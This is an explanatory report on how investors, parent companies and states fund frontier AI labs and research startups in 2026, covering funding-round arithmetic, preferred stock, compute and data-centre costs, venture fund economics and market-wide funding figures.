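# How investors and governments fund frontier AI labs and startups, and how the money shapes the models they build

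## The developers, their investors and how a funding round works

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Several dozen companies, many of them in the United States and China, train such models or are trying to. Most of them don't earn enough from customers to cover the cost, so they raise the rest from investors: venture capital firms, chip and cloud companies, state investment funds, banks and members of the public who buy shares.

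These investors want different things and can wait for different lengths of time. It is an open question whether the source of the money changes which models companies build, how fast they build them and how safe the models are. Answering it requires knowing who the companies are, who funds them and what investors get in return.

### Large labs and research startups

A large lab is a company that already trains frontier models. OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT and the programming agent Codex. OpenAI (2026) reported in March that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users. Anthropic makes the Claude models and sells them mainly to businesses and software developers. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes the Gemini models, which run in many Google products.

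A research startup, or "neolab", is a young company, often founded by well-known researchers, that raises large sums to develop new models before it has much revenue. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever started in 2024, has announced a single product, a safe AI that is far more capable than people. World Labs works on world models, which predict how an environment will change, whereas language models predict the next piece of text. Ineffable Intelligence trains agents by trial and error in simulators because it believes human writing can only teach a model what people already know.

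The startups have raised much less money than the large labs. Radical Ventures, a venture firm that owns part of World Labs and several similar companies, counts more than 40 research startups that have raised about $40 billion over three years, against nearly $400 billion for the large labs in total. Individual startups can still raise a lot very early. Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion within four months of its launch and was valued at $32 billion less than a year later. It had no public roadmap, and its investors had little to examine except the people and the plan.

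OpenAI and Anthropic both began as groups of researchers with an unproven idea. According to Radical Ventures, they raised a combined $5.3 billion in the seven years between OpenAI's founding and the release of ChatGPT. Investors in today's startups often cite the two companies as evidence that a new team can reach the frontier.

### Three ways to pay for a model

OpenAI, Anthropic and the research startups rely on outside investors. They sell shares, usually every several months to two years, and spend the proceeds on staff and compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models).

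Google DeepMind and the AI teams at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, draw on a parent company's profits instead of holding funding rounds. Their managers argue for a budget inside the parent company. An outsider who wants a stake in Gemini has to buy shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, which also means investing in its advertising business. This kind of funding now also depends on investors to some extent. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted that Google had announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out.

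The Chinese lab DeepSeek took a third route. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reports that until June 2026 all its money came from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had also started. DeepSeek then sold shares to outsiders for the first time, raising about 50 billion yuan (roughly $7 billion), of which Liang himself put in about 20 billion. An unnamed source quoted in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) said that the company was worth about 400 billion yuan after the deal, and that Liang's decision to lead the round would ensure he still steered the firm.

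That last claim looks a little strong. At a valuation of 400 billion yuan, the outside investors' 30 billion bought 7.5 percent of DeepSeek. If they had supplied the whole 50 billion, they would have held 12.5 percent, still far from a majority. Liang's control seems to rest mostly on what he already owned. His investment did show the others that he was committed to his plan. He had told them bluntly that DeepSeek would do whatever made its models more intelligent and had no interest in anything else.

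### Who the investors are

The table sets out the main kinds of investor. The periods are typical ones, and individual contracts differ.

| Investor | Whose money | How long the investor can wait | What the investor wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture fund | Pension funds, university endowments, wealthy families | About ten years, sometimes with extensions | A few very large gains that pay for many failures |
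| Strategic investor | A company's own cash | As long as its managers and shareholders allow | A customer, a supplier or access to technology, as well as a profit |
| Sovereign fund | A state's savings or reserves | Often decades | Returns for the state, sometimes with benefits for its economy |
| Public shareholder | Individuals' savings, held directly or through funds | No fixed term; the holder can sell on any trading day | A higher share price, or dividends |
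| Lender | Banks' and bondholders' money | Until the date in the loan contract | Interest and repayment on time |

Venture funds are unusually tolerant of failure. A fund that puts equal sums into ten companies and loses its whole investment in nine needs the tenth to grow more than tenfold to make a profit. Radical Ventures applies this reasoning to research startups, where most will not reach the frontier but one that does may justify the whole portfolio. A founder with a risky idea and no customers can therefore get money from a venture fund when no bank would lend to her.

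In the largest rounds, however, venture funds supply little of the cash. OpenAI's announcement of its $122 billion round in March 2026 named about thirty investors, including venture firms such as Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from the chip maker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. OpenAI describes all three as strategic partners. Together they account for $110 billion, or 90 percent of the round. Individual investors put in about $3 billion more through their banks, which leaves less than $9 billion from all the other named investors, including Microsoft.

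Sovereign funds also differ from one another. GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, led Anthropic's $30 billion round of February 2026 with the investment firm Coatue. GIC (2026) says it had already invested significantly in the company's previous round, and it describes investing early and continuing to invest as a "lifecycle" approach. MGX, a technology investor set up by Abu Dhabi, operates partly like a venture firm. Varghese (2026) reports in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* that MGX closed its first fund with $49 billion in investor commitments.

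Public investors can buy a company's shares once it lists them on a stock exchange in an initial public offering, or IPO. Anthropic did so in November 2026 and set aside up to 20 percent of the shares on offer for individual investors, according to Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. The company sold its shares at $83 each. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported a first trade at $111.50 and a peak of $114.99, which briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion. The price closed at $97.17 that day and at $88.91 the next. These changes did not affect how much Anthropic had raised, because after the offering investors trade with one another. The share price can affect later fundraising, since a company that wants to sell more shares has to do so at around the market price.

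Unlike the other funders, a lender earns only the interest in its contract even if a lab's value triples, so lenders care about steady income and about assets they could claim if the borrower fails. A research startup usually has neither, but large labs can borrow. OpenAI announced in March that a group of banks would lend it up to about $4.7 billion on demand, and it had not borrowed any of that money at the time.

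### A funding round, step by step

A round begins with a price. The company and one or two lead investors agree what the whole business is worth before any new money arrives, which is the pre-money valuation. Dividing that figure by the number of existing shares gives the price of one share. The company then creates new shares and sells them at that price to the leads and to any other investors it admits. The post-money valuation is the price on the whole company afterwards, counting the cash that has just come in:

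post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + money raised

new investors' share = money raised ÷ post-money valuation

Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $30 billion in its February round at a post-money valuation of $380 billion. The pre-money valuation was therefore $350 billion, and the new investors' share was 30 ÷ 380, or about 7.9 percent. Dividing by the pre-money valuation is a common mistake and gives 8.6 percent, which is too high. Anthropic named almost forty investors in the round, so each bought about 0.2 percent of the company on average.

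**Example: what happens to the earlier owners**

Suppose Anthropic had 3.5 billion shares before the round, worth $100 each. To raise $30 billion, it creates 300 million more, bringing the total to 3.8 billion. An early employee with 35 million shares owned 1 percent of the company before the round and owns 0.92 percent after it, a reduction called dilution. Her shares are still worth $3.5 billion, because the company's value rose by the $30 billion it raised.

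Dilution leaves existing investors worse off only if the company spends the new money badly. In May 2026 Anthropic raised another $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. If it issued no other shares in between, the February investors' stake fell from 7.9 percent to about 7.4 percent, while its value rose from $30 billion to about $71 billion.

The size of an undisclosed round can also be estimated by multiplying the new investors' stake by the post-money valuation. DeepSeek did not disclose how much it raised in its second round, in autumn 2026. Chinese company records show that the new investors' joint vehicle held 17.3 percent afterwards, and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) put the post-money valuation at about 615.5 billion yuan. That implies a round of roughly 106 billion yuan, close to the 105.5 billion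 in earlier press reports. The valuation is less certain than the stake, however, and may itself derive from those reports.

The total a company announces can include money that investors have not yet paid. OpenAI announced $122 billion in "committed capital", but Bloomberg reported that $35 billion of Amazon's part depended on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone. The total can also include proceeds from shares sold by existing owners, which don't go to the company. Anthropic (2026) reported gross IPO proceeds of $93.5 billion, of which it received $91.6 billion. The other $1.9 billion or so went to the selling shareholders.

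A company's valuation is the price a few investors paid for a small stake, scaled up to the whole company. The investors who settled on $380 billion for Anthropic in February bought less than a twelfth of it, and nobody had offered to buy the rest at that price.

### Preferred stock, and why owning is different from controlling

Investors in private companies usually buy preferred stock, which carries more rights than the ordinary shares that founders and employees hold. The most common extra right is to get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything if the company is sold or closes down.

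**Example: a startup that sells for less than its valuation**

Investors pay $1 billion for 20 percent of a startup, at a post-money valuation of $5 billion. Two years later a larger company buys the startup for $2 billion. With ordinary shares, the investors would receive 20 percent of that, or $400 million. With preferred stock, they can take their $1 billion back first, recovering their full investment even though the startup has lost more than half its value. The founders and employees divide what is left.

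This protection matters most for research startups, where a sale at a disappointing price is a realistic outcome. It also means the headline valuation somewhat overstates the company's value, because it prices unprotected shares as if they were protected.

Investors can also buy convertible notes, which are loans that can later turn into shares. In *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*, Nolan (2026) found from an April filing that Amazon's investment of about $8 billion in Anthropic had grown to some $74 billion on paper, with $42.2 billion in convertible notes and $32 billion in non-voting preferred stock.

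An ordinary share carries a claim on profits and a vote on how the company is run, but a company can also issue shares that carry only one of these. After the IPO, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 percent, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), which draws on the company's prospectus. Both hold a class of share with the same claim on profits as an ordinary share but no vote on general matters, including the election of directors. A single share held by the founders' holding company carries 50.1 percent of the general vote and no claim on profits.

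Such an investor can still have influence. Several of Anthropic's shareholders also sell it chips or computing capacity, and their contracts specify when it can draw on further financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner rightly adds that having these rights doesn't show that a supplier has ever used them to apply pressure.

Investors can also decline to buy. In September 2026 OpenAI was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Interest fell short, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that the company had lowered its target to at most $20 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation. Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that investors had sent the first $11 billion of that in early November. On 1 December OpenAI was still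 looking for the rest.

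## What a frontier model costs and who can pay for it

Compute is the largest expense for companies that develop frontier models. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, about 55 percent of its $16.286 billion in revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). A year earlier it had spent $2.334 billion, twice its revenue at the time. Revenue has since grown faster than compute spending, though not steadily. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that compute spending was 58 percent of revenue in the third quarter.

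### Where the money goes

A company pays for the final training run, which produces the model it releases. It also pays for earlier experiments, some of which fail, and for training models it never releases. It has to pay staff and buy or create training data. After the release, it pays for inference, the compute used to answer customers' requests.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI compute and spending, has broken down the expenses of MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, Chinese companies that listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, come from their listing documents. The Anthropic figures come from press reports and are less certain.

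| Share of expenses | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference compute | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | Included with staff | 27% | 15% |
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

The table has no separate row for data. Compute used to produce synthetic data (training text generated by other models) counts as R&D compute, and purchased data probably falls under "other".

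Inference costs rise with sales, so customers largely pay for them. But a company pays for R&D compute before the model earns anything, and the amount doesn't depend on how many customers it later attracts. Marciniak (2026) argues in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that such up-front costs favor companies that can fund big projects themselves or reserve computing capacity long before they need it. Better models then bring in customers, whose payments fund the next round of infrastructure.

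Even with large sales, Anthropic spends most of its compute budget on research. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) found that less than a third of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026, or under $3 billion, went to serving customers. This was less than a fifth of revenue, but Anthropic still made an operating loss of $693 million over those six months. It could in principle stop developing new models and profit from its existing ones, but its customers would probably soon move to a rival's newer model.

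### Why the final run is a small part of the total

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' spending on final training runs with their total spending on R&D compute. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which 9.6 percent went to final runs for released models such as GPT-4.5. The share was 12.3 percent at Z.ai, which spent $216 million over a year, and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, which spent $141 million.

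For the two Chinese companies, the R&D totals come from the listing documents. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of most final runs from the number of calculations involved:

cost of a run = calculations ÷ (chip's peak calculations per second × fraction of peak achieved × 3,600) × price of one chip for an hour

**Example: pricing a training run**

A training run of 10^26 calculations on Nvidia's H800 chips would cost about $225 million if the chips ran at 25 percent of their top speed and rented for $2.00 an hour each. Both figures fall within the ranges Denain and Wu assume, which are 15 to 35 percent for the main part of training and $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. An H800 can perform up to 9.89 × 10^14 calculations a second, so at 25 percent it performs about 8.9 × 10^17 an hour, and the run needs 112 million chip-hours. A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish it in 47 days. If the final run uses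 a tenth of the company's R&D compute, as at OpenAI, all of its R&D compute would cost about $2.25 billion.

Most of the other nine-tenths goes to finding out what will work. A bad idea that reaches the final run can waste weeks of time on a company's largest cluster, so researchers try ideas on small models first and then on larger ones. They also spend compute on synthetic data and on basic research that may never reach a product. Some of the money goes to chip time lost when experiments crash, need debugging or leave machines idle between runs, so the final run's share of the calculations is larger than its share of the spending.

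The exact percentages are uncertain. MiniMax's depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose final run cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent, close to the other two. The general finding still looks solid because it holds for companies in two countries, with budgets that differ by a factor of more than twenty.

### How fast costs are rising

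Estimates in *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) put the growth in training costs at about 2- to 3.5-fold a year. An earlier Epoch AI study of 45 frontier models found that the cost of the final training run, including energy and hardware depreciation, grew 2.4-fold a year.

More recent data fall near the bottom of the range. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the record cost of a training run in Epoch's database up to July 2026. The record has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in March 2023, or about twofold a year, to hundreds of millions of dollars. The true figure may be higher, because labs publish little about their newest models and the database may lack the most expensive runs.

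The computation used in a frontier training run has grown faster than the run's price, increasing roughly fivefold a year since 2020 by Epoch AI's estimate. Better chips explain part of the difference. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* describes an Epoch study of 500 AI clusters in which the number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. A cluster's computing power therefore grew about 2.6-fold a year, while its owner had to buy only 1.6 times as many chips.

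Total compute spending has grown faster than the cost of any single training run. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that compute spending is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI put OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

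Some of this growth comes from having more customers, but more of it probably comes from changes in how developers improve their models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that gains come increasingly from techniques applied after initial training, including letting a model use more compute to work through a problem before it answers. The extra compute raises the cost of each answer, both in research and in serving customers.

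If a company's compute needs triple each year, it needs $1 billion of compute this year, $3 billion next year and $9 billion the year after. An investor who funds only the first year covers less than a tenth of the three-year cost. Labs also commit to computing capacity well in advance. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* that Anthropic expected to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure.

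### The price of 100,000 chips

ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts the hardware cost of nearly 2,200 Nvidia racks in the United States at just over $5.6 billion, or about $2.5 million a rack. An Nvidia GB200 rack holds 72 chips, so a 100,000-chip cluster needs about 1,390 racks, which would cost roughly $3.5 billion at that price. Each rack draws around 130 kilowatts, so the cluster would draw about 180 megawatts, excluding cooling.

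The owner also needs a building, a network and a connection to the grid. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Epoch AI earlier estimated $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. At the newer figure, the complete 180-megawatt site would cost about $7 billion up front.

Chips lose their value within years, so the annual cost matters as much as the purchase price. In a more recent Epoch AI model, which spreads the purchase over the equipment's working life, the annual cost is $8.5 million per megawatt, or about $1.5 billion for the 100,000-chip cluster. This figure depends heavily on how long the chips stay useful. For a one-gigawatt site, the annual cost is about $13 billion if they last three years and $7 billion if they last seven.

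Electricity adds much less to the cost. Under the cost model's assumptions (8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, servers running at 71 percent of capacity, and 14 percent extra for cooling and other overhead), a one-gigawatt site spends about $590 million a year on power, around 7 percent of the total. It may therefore make sense for a lab to pay double the usual electricity price to open its data centre sooner.

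The largest labs have moved well beyond clusters of this size. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) drew on projections that a frontier run in 2030 could need five gigawatts and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, and concluded that no startup could raise that much. The cost estimate was reasonable, since five gigawatts at $38 billion per gigawatt comes to $190 billion. But Belfield underestimated how much investors would provide. Anthropic raised about $187 billion in 2026 from its two private rounds and its IPO.

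### How long a startup's money lasts

Research startups mostly rent their computing power. Reflection AI, which develops open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download), pays $150 million a month for space on a SpaceX computing campus, according to FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*. At $2.00 per chip per hour, that would rent about 100,000 chips. Newer chips cost more to rent, so Reflection probably has fewer.

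**Example: months of rent**

Reflection has raised about $4.6 billion, enough to pay rent of $150 million a month for about 31 months if it spends nothing else. If each of its roughly 230 employees also costs $1 million a year, the money lasts about 27 months.

Both figures assume that the rent stays flat. If Reflection tripled its compute after a year, to match OpenAI's rate of growth, it would spend $1.8 billion in that first year and $450 million a month after that. Even without paying any staff, it would run out of money after about 18 months.

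AMI Labs, the startup of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. That would pay for about seven months of compute at Reflection's rent, but AMI is pursuing a different kind of model and may never want that much. FutureSearch's central forecast is that AMI will have 28 megawatts of compute at the end of 2028. At Epoch's cost per megawatt, that would cost about $240 million a year, so the $1.03 billion would last more than four years.

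Either side can end Reflection's lease on 90 days' notice, so Reflection is committed to only about $450 million at any time. This protects Reflection if fundraising goes badly, but the same clause lets SpaceX give the chips to a customer that pays more. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) describes a reported contract under which Anthropic pays xAI, SpaceX's AI business, $1.25 billion a month, more than eight times Reflection's rent.

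### Why following costs less than leading

A company that wants to match last year's model can avoid much of this expense. Researchers keep finding algorithms that reach the same performance with less computation, and the ideas spread through papers and rumours. A developer can also start from an open-weight model instead of training one from scratch, or use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. Even knowing that something is possible helps, because a follower can concentrate on the approaches most likely to work.

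**Example: the leader's bill and the follower's**

Matching an existing model can become cheaper even as matching the newest one becomes more expensive. Suppose, using invented rates, that a frontier training run costs $500 million this year, that the cost of the leading run grows 2.5-fold a year, and that the computation needed to match any given model falls by two-thirds a year. Next year the leader would pay $1.25 billion for a new model, and a follower would pay about $167 million to match the old one.

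If followers can skip experiments, final training runs should take up a larger share of their R&D compute. The share at MiniMax, 22.6 percent, fits this prediction, but the 12.3 percent at Z.ai does not. With data from only three companies, Denain and Wu draw no conclusion.

In early 2025 DeepSeek drew wide attention to how cheaply a lab could follow the leaders. Its technical report on the V3 model put the training cost at $5.6 million, based on 2.788 million hours of H800 chip time at an assumed rent of $2.00 an hour. The figure covered only the final run, though many people took it for the cost of developing the model. DeepSeek stated that it excluded earlier research and experiments, and it also left out salaries. If the final run took a tenth of V3's R&D compute, the total compute bill would have been about $56 million, which was still very cheap. In September 2025 DeepSeek published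 a smaller figure, $294,000 for its R1 reasoning model, which covered only the extra training on top of V3.

DeepSeek no longer looks like a cheap operation. Its two funding rounds in 2026 brought in roughly 156 billion yuan, or about $22 billion.

How far followers trail the leaders depends on the task. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Woodward and Rogoyski describe British and American government tests in which it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. In March, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reported that the best public models could complete just over half of a similar simulated attack. If the two tests are comparable,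 Kimi K3 was around half a year behind.

The gap was wider on harder work. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program in 41 software-exploitation tasks, while the most capable closed models did so in about 20 on average. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have seen a difference this large.

Labs that follow the leaders also earn less. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10 percent as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic.

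### What different sums buy

A good specialised model costs tens of millions of dollars, or perhaps a few hundred million including staff. Denain and Wu's central estimate for the final training run of MiniMax's Hailuo 02 is $18 million. That implies about $80 million of R&D compute, based on the company's ratio of final runs to other research.

A general-purpose model about a year behind the leaders probably costs $1 billion to $2 billion a year. MiniMax and Z.ai were spending at annual rates of about $420 million and $620 million in 2025, and costs have since risen by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Even a well-funded lab may not get that close to the leaders. Reflection's first model, Beam 1.0, scored 30 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of model capability, when the fifth-best model scored 54. The startup Thinking Machines has raised more than $2 billion, and its model Inkling scores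 about 25.

Competing at the frontier costs tens of billions of dollars a year. Anthropic is spending on compute at an annual rate of close to $40 billion. If more than half of that still goes to R&D, a newcomer with no customers would need at least $20 billion a year to match Anthropic's research. Google can pay that from its other businesses, and OpenAI and Anthropic can combine revenue with investors' money. Safe Superintelligence, the best funded of the six startups that FutureSearch examined, has raised about $8 billion in total, which would cover less than five months of that spending. Radical Ventures counts about $40 billion in funding across more than 40 research startups, which together would keep one of them at the frontier for at most two years.

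## How venture funds choose between large labs and startups

No research startup can yet spend as much as the large labs, so a venture fund that backs a startup accepts a small chance of a very large gain. A fund that buys shares in OpenAI or Anthropic is much less likely to lose everything, but it pays a price that already reflects expectations of enormous success. In 2026 some of the biggest venture firms did both, and several now own shares in competing companies.

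### How a few winners pay for the rest

Venture funds rely on a few large gains, which can be concentrated in a single company. PitchBook-NVCA (2026), a quarterly survey of the US market by the data company PitchBook and the National Venture Capital Association, counted about 870 exits in the first half of 2026. An exit is a sale or stock market listing that lets investors turn their shares into cash. The companies were worth a total of $2.19 trillion at exit. SpaceX accounted for $1.7 trillion of that, or 78 percent, so a fund with shares in every other company would still have missed most of the value.

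The price a fund pays determines how large a winner has to become.

**Example: a tenfold return on two stakes**

Ignoring dilution, a fund's return is the company's value when the fund sells, divided by the post-money valuation when it bought. A fund that joined Anthropic's May 2026 round at $965 billion needs the company to reach $9.65 trillion to make ten times its money. Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in the same quarter, according to KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q2 2026* (2026), at a reported valuation of $5.1 billion. A fund that joined that round would make the same return if the company reached $51 billion.

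The second target, $51 billion, is far more ordinary. At the end of June, at least six private US companies had valuations above that, including the payments company Stripe and the defence company Anduril. No venture-backed company has come close to the first target of $9.65 trillion. NVCA (2026) put the combined valuation of all 992 US "unicorns", private companies valued at $1 billion or more, at $5.7 trillion in September.

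Ineffable is also much more likely to fail. A fund can accept that if the possible gain is large enough.

**Example: a probable loss that is still worth buying**

Suppose a startup has a 10 percent chance of returning thirty times the investment and a 90 percent chance of returning nothing. The expected return is three times the investment (0.1 × 30). Ineffable would have to be worth $153 billion to return thirty times the investment.

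The expected return depends almost entirely on the assumed 10 percent chance of success. At 3.3 percent, the fund expects only to get its money back, and at 2 percent it expects to lose 40 percent of it. Investors probably can't reliably tell a 10 percent chance from a 3 percent chance when a company has a famous founder, a research plan and no product.

Investing in several startups reduces a fund's risk, but less than it might seem. If a fund backs ten companies that each have an independent 10 percent chance of success, there is a 35 percent chance that all ten fail (0.9 to the tenth power). With forty companies, the chance falls to 1.5 percent. But the research startups' chances aren't independent, because they compete for the same researchers and chips, and many would do worse at the same time if the large labs' methods kept improving or investors lost interest in AI.

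Dilution also hurts investors in startups more than investors in large labs, because startups have most of their fundraising ahead of them. If Ineffable sells 15 percent of itself in each of four later rounds, its first investors' stake shrinks by almost half, and the company must then be worth about $98 billion for them to earn a tenfold return.

For investors to expect a threefold return from Anthropic at $965 billion, its average outcome would have to be a valuation of about $2.9 trillion. Many would accept a lower return because they expect to lose money less often and get it back sooner. Anthropic's share price and valuation on its first day of trading imply about 17.4 billion shares. If the company issued few other shares after May, investors in the May round paid about $59 each. At the second day's closing price of $88.91, they had made about 50 percent in six months, and investors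 in the February round had roughly three and a half times their money. For most of them these are still paper gains, since venture firms usually can't sell shares in a newly listed company until a lock-up period ends.

Gains like February's will be harder to repeat at today's prices, but they explain why a fund with access to a large lab could get both safety and a venture-sized return from the same investment.

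### Why large funds make large bets

A venture firm usually hopes that one successful company will return the value of the whole fund. Whether a company can do this depends on the fund's size as well as on the company itself.

**Example: returning a $1 billion fund**

A fund that owns 10 percent of a company gets $1 billion back when the company is worth $10 billion. If it owns 0.1 percent, the company must be worth $1 trillion for the fund to get the same amount. A 10 percent stake in Ineffable would cost $510 million at its reported valuation, about half of a $1 billion fund. A 0.1 percent stake in Anthropic would have cost $965 million in May, nearly the whole fund.

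A $1 billion fund therefore can't buy a big enough stake in a large lab to return the whole fund, unless it invests almost everything in that one company. If a $10 billion fund pays $20 million for 10 percent of a new startup, the startup has to reach a value of $100 billion for that stake to return the fund, and even a very good outcome of $5 billion would barely affect the fund's results. A fund that size needs companies that can each take hundreds of millions of dollars, and only large labs and a few unusually expensive startups can.

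Large funds now hold a greater share of venture money. In the first half of 2026, Andreessen Horowitz raised $14.2 billion, Founders Fund $10.6 billion and Thrive Capital $10 billion, together 48 percent of all the money US venture funds raised. Through September, according to NVCA, funds of $500 million or more raised 78 percent of the money but made up 6 percent of the funds that closed. PitchBook's *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (2025) found that such funds held almost 59 percent of the money venture firms had raised but not yet invested, up from 40 percent a decade earlier.

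Management fees also give venture firms a reason to grow. Firms commonly charge investors around 2 percent of the fund each year, so a $10 billion fund can bring in about $200 million a year before it has made any profit. This rewards firms for raising more money than small startups can use, though it doesn't determine which AI company a firm chooses.

Ginger Chambless of J.P. Morgan, writing in the PitchBook-NVCA survey, sees venture investing splitting into two businesses. Some firms take a few very large positions in frontier AI companies, which she compares to private infrastructure finance because the investments are large and long-term and depend on access to compute. Others buy small stakes in many young companies, as venture funds traditionally have. Research startups fit neither model well, because they are as uncertain as any new company but cost far more. In the first half of 2026,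 the median AI company raising a Series A round (usually a startup's first large one) had a pre-money valuation of $83 million, compared with about $4 billion for Ineffable.

PitchBook-NVCA suggests that a large fund can pay a high price early for a sizable stake, instead of competing later for a small share of a more expensive round, and this may still be the cheaper choice. Valuations offer some support, since the median AI company was valued at about twice the median non-AI company at Series A and 6.6 times as much at Series D and later. But the late-stage gap partly reflects the success of the AI companies that got that far, which include OpenAI and Anthropic.

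Paying a high price for a startup is a problem for a fund if the startup never raises another round. Dina (2026), in *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half*, reports price data from Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies. Companies that had last raised money in 2021, when valuations were high, traded at a median discount of 59 percent to their last price, while those that had raised in 2026 traded at no discount. A fund that buys a stake in a research startup in 2026 can report a high value for it for several years without learning whether anyone would pay that much.

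### Where the money went in 2026

Crunchbase, a database of startup funding, and the accounting firm KPMG, which uses PitchBook's data, each publish a widely used set of global figures. Riley's *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (2026) and International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) both report Crunchbase's figures. PitchBook's own survey with the NVCA covers only companies headquartered in the United States.

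| 2026 | January to March | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| World total, Crunchbase | $305 billion | $205 billion | $159 billion |
| World total, KPMG | $333 billion | $227 billion | $171 billion |
| US total, PitchBook data | $267 billion | $145 billion | $98 billion |
| AI share of world total, Crunchbase | 81% | Over 70% | 64% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's share of Crunchbase total | 50% | 32% | Neither among the largest rounds |
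| Companies raising $1 billion or more, Crunchbase | 14 | 16 | 27 |
| Deals worldwide as first published, KPMG | 8,464 | 8,440 | 8,341 |

The 81 percent figure comes from Crunchbase's first report on the quarter, which CryptoRank (2026) reposted. That report put the total slightly lower, at $297 billion. Over nine months, Crunchbase's figures total $669 billion and KPMG's total $731 billion. The gap of about 9 percent probably comes from differences in which deals the two databases include and which they count as venture. Both show funding falling by about a third in the second quarter, then by about a quarter in the third.

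OpenAI and Anthropic announced rounds worth $217 billion in the first half. That was 43 percent of Crunchbase's global total, 39 percent of KPMG's and 53 percent of the US total. People often quote these percentages without saying which total they refer to.

The two companies also account for almost all of the decline since the winter. Without them, Crunchbase's total was about $153 billion in the first quarter, $140 billion in the second and at most $159 billion in the third. The rest of the market was larger than in 2025, when all startups together raised an average of $110 billion a quarter.

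Some of the $217 billion was not new cash. PitchBook-NVCA notes that investors had already committed $15 billion of Anthropic's $65 billion round in May, and $35 billion of OpenAI's round depended on later events. Leaving out both sums reduces the two companies' share of Crunchbase's first-half total from 43 to about 36 percent.

#### Large rounds and small ones

Rounds of $100 million or more took 87.5 percent of US venture money in the first half of 2026, up from 67 percent in 2025 and 56 percent in 2024. Five companies received $195.6 billion, almost three-quarters of the US total, according to the first-quarter survey by PitchBook-NVCA (2026). In 2025, half of the money went into 0.05 percent of deals, or about eight deals, according to the year-end survey by PitchBook-NVCA (2026).

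Funding for ordinary startups held roughly steady in dollars while the large labs raised money, although it looked small as a share of the total. US rounds below $100 million raised about $94 billion in 2024, $106 billion in 2025, and $51.4 billion in the first half of 2026, an annual rate of about $103 billion. Companies outside AI raised $57 billion in that half-year, slightly above the 2025 pace. These amounts don't support the claim that the large labs took money away from ordinary startups, but they can't show whether those startups would have raised more without the labs.

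AI companies took 86 percent of US venture money in the first half of the year and 82.7 percent over the first nine months, which implies around 70 percent for the third quarter. They made up only 43 percent of deals in the first half, so their large share of the money comes mainly from the size of their rounds.

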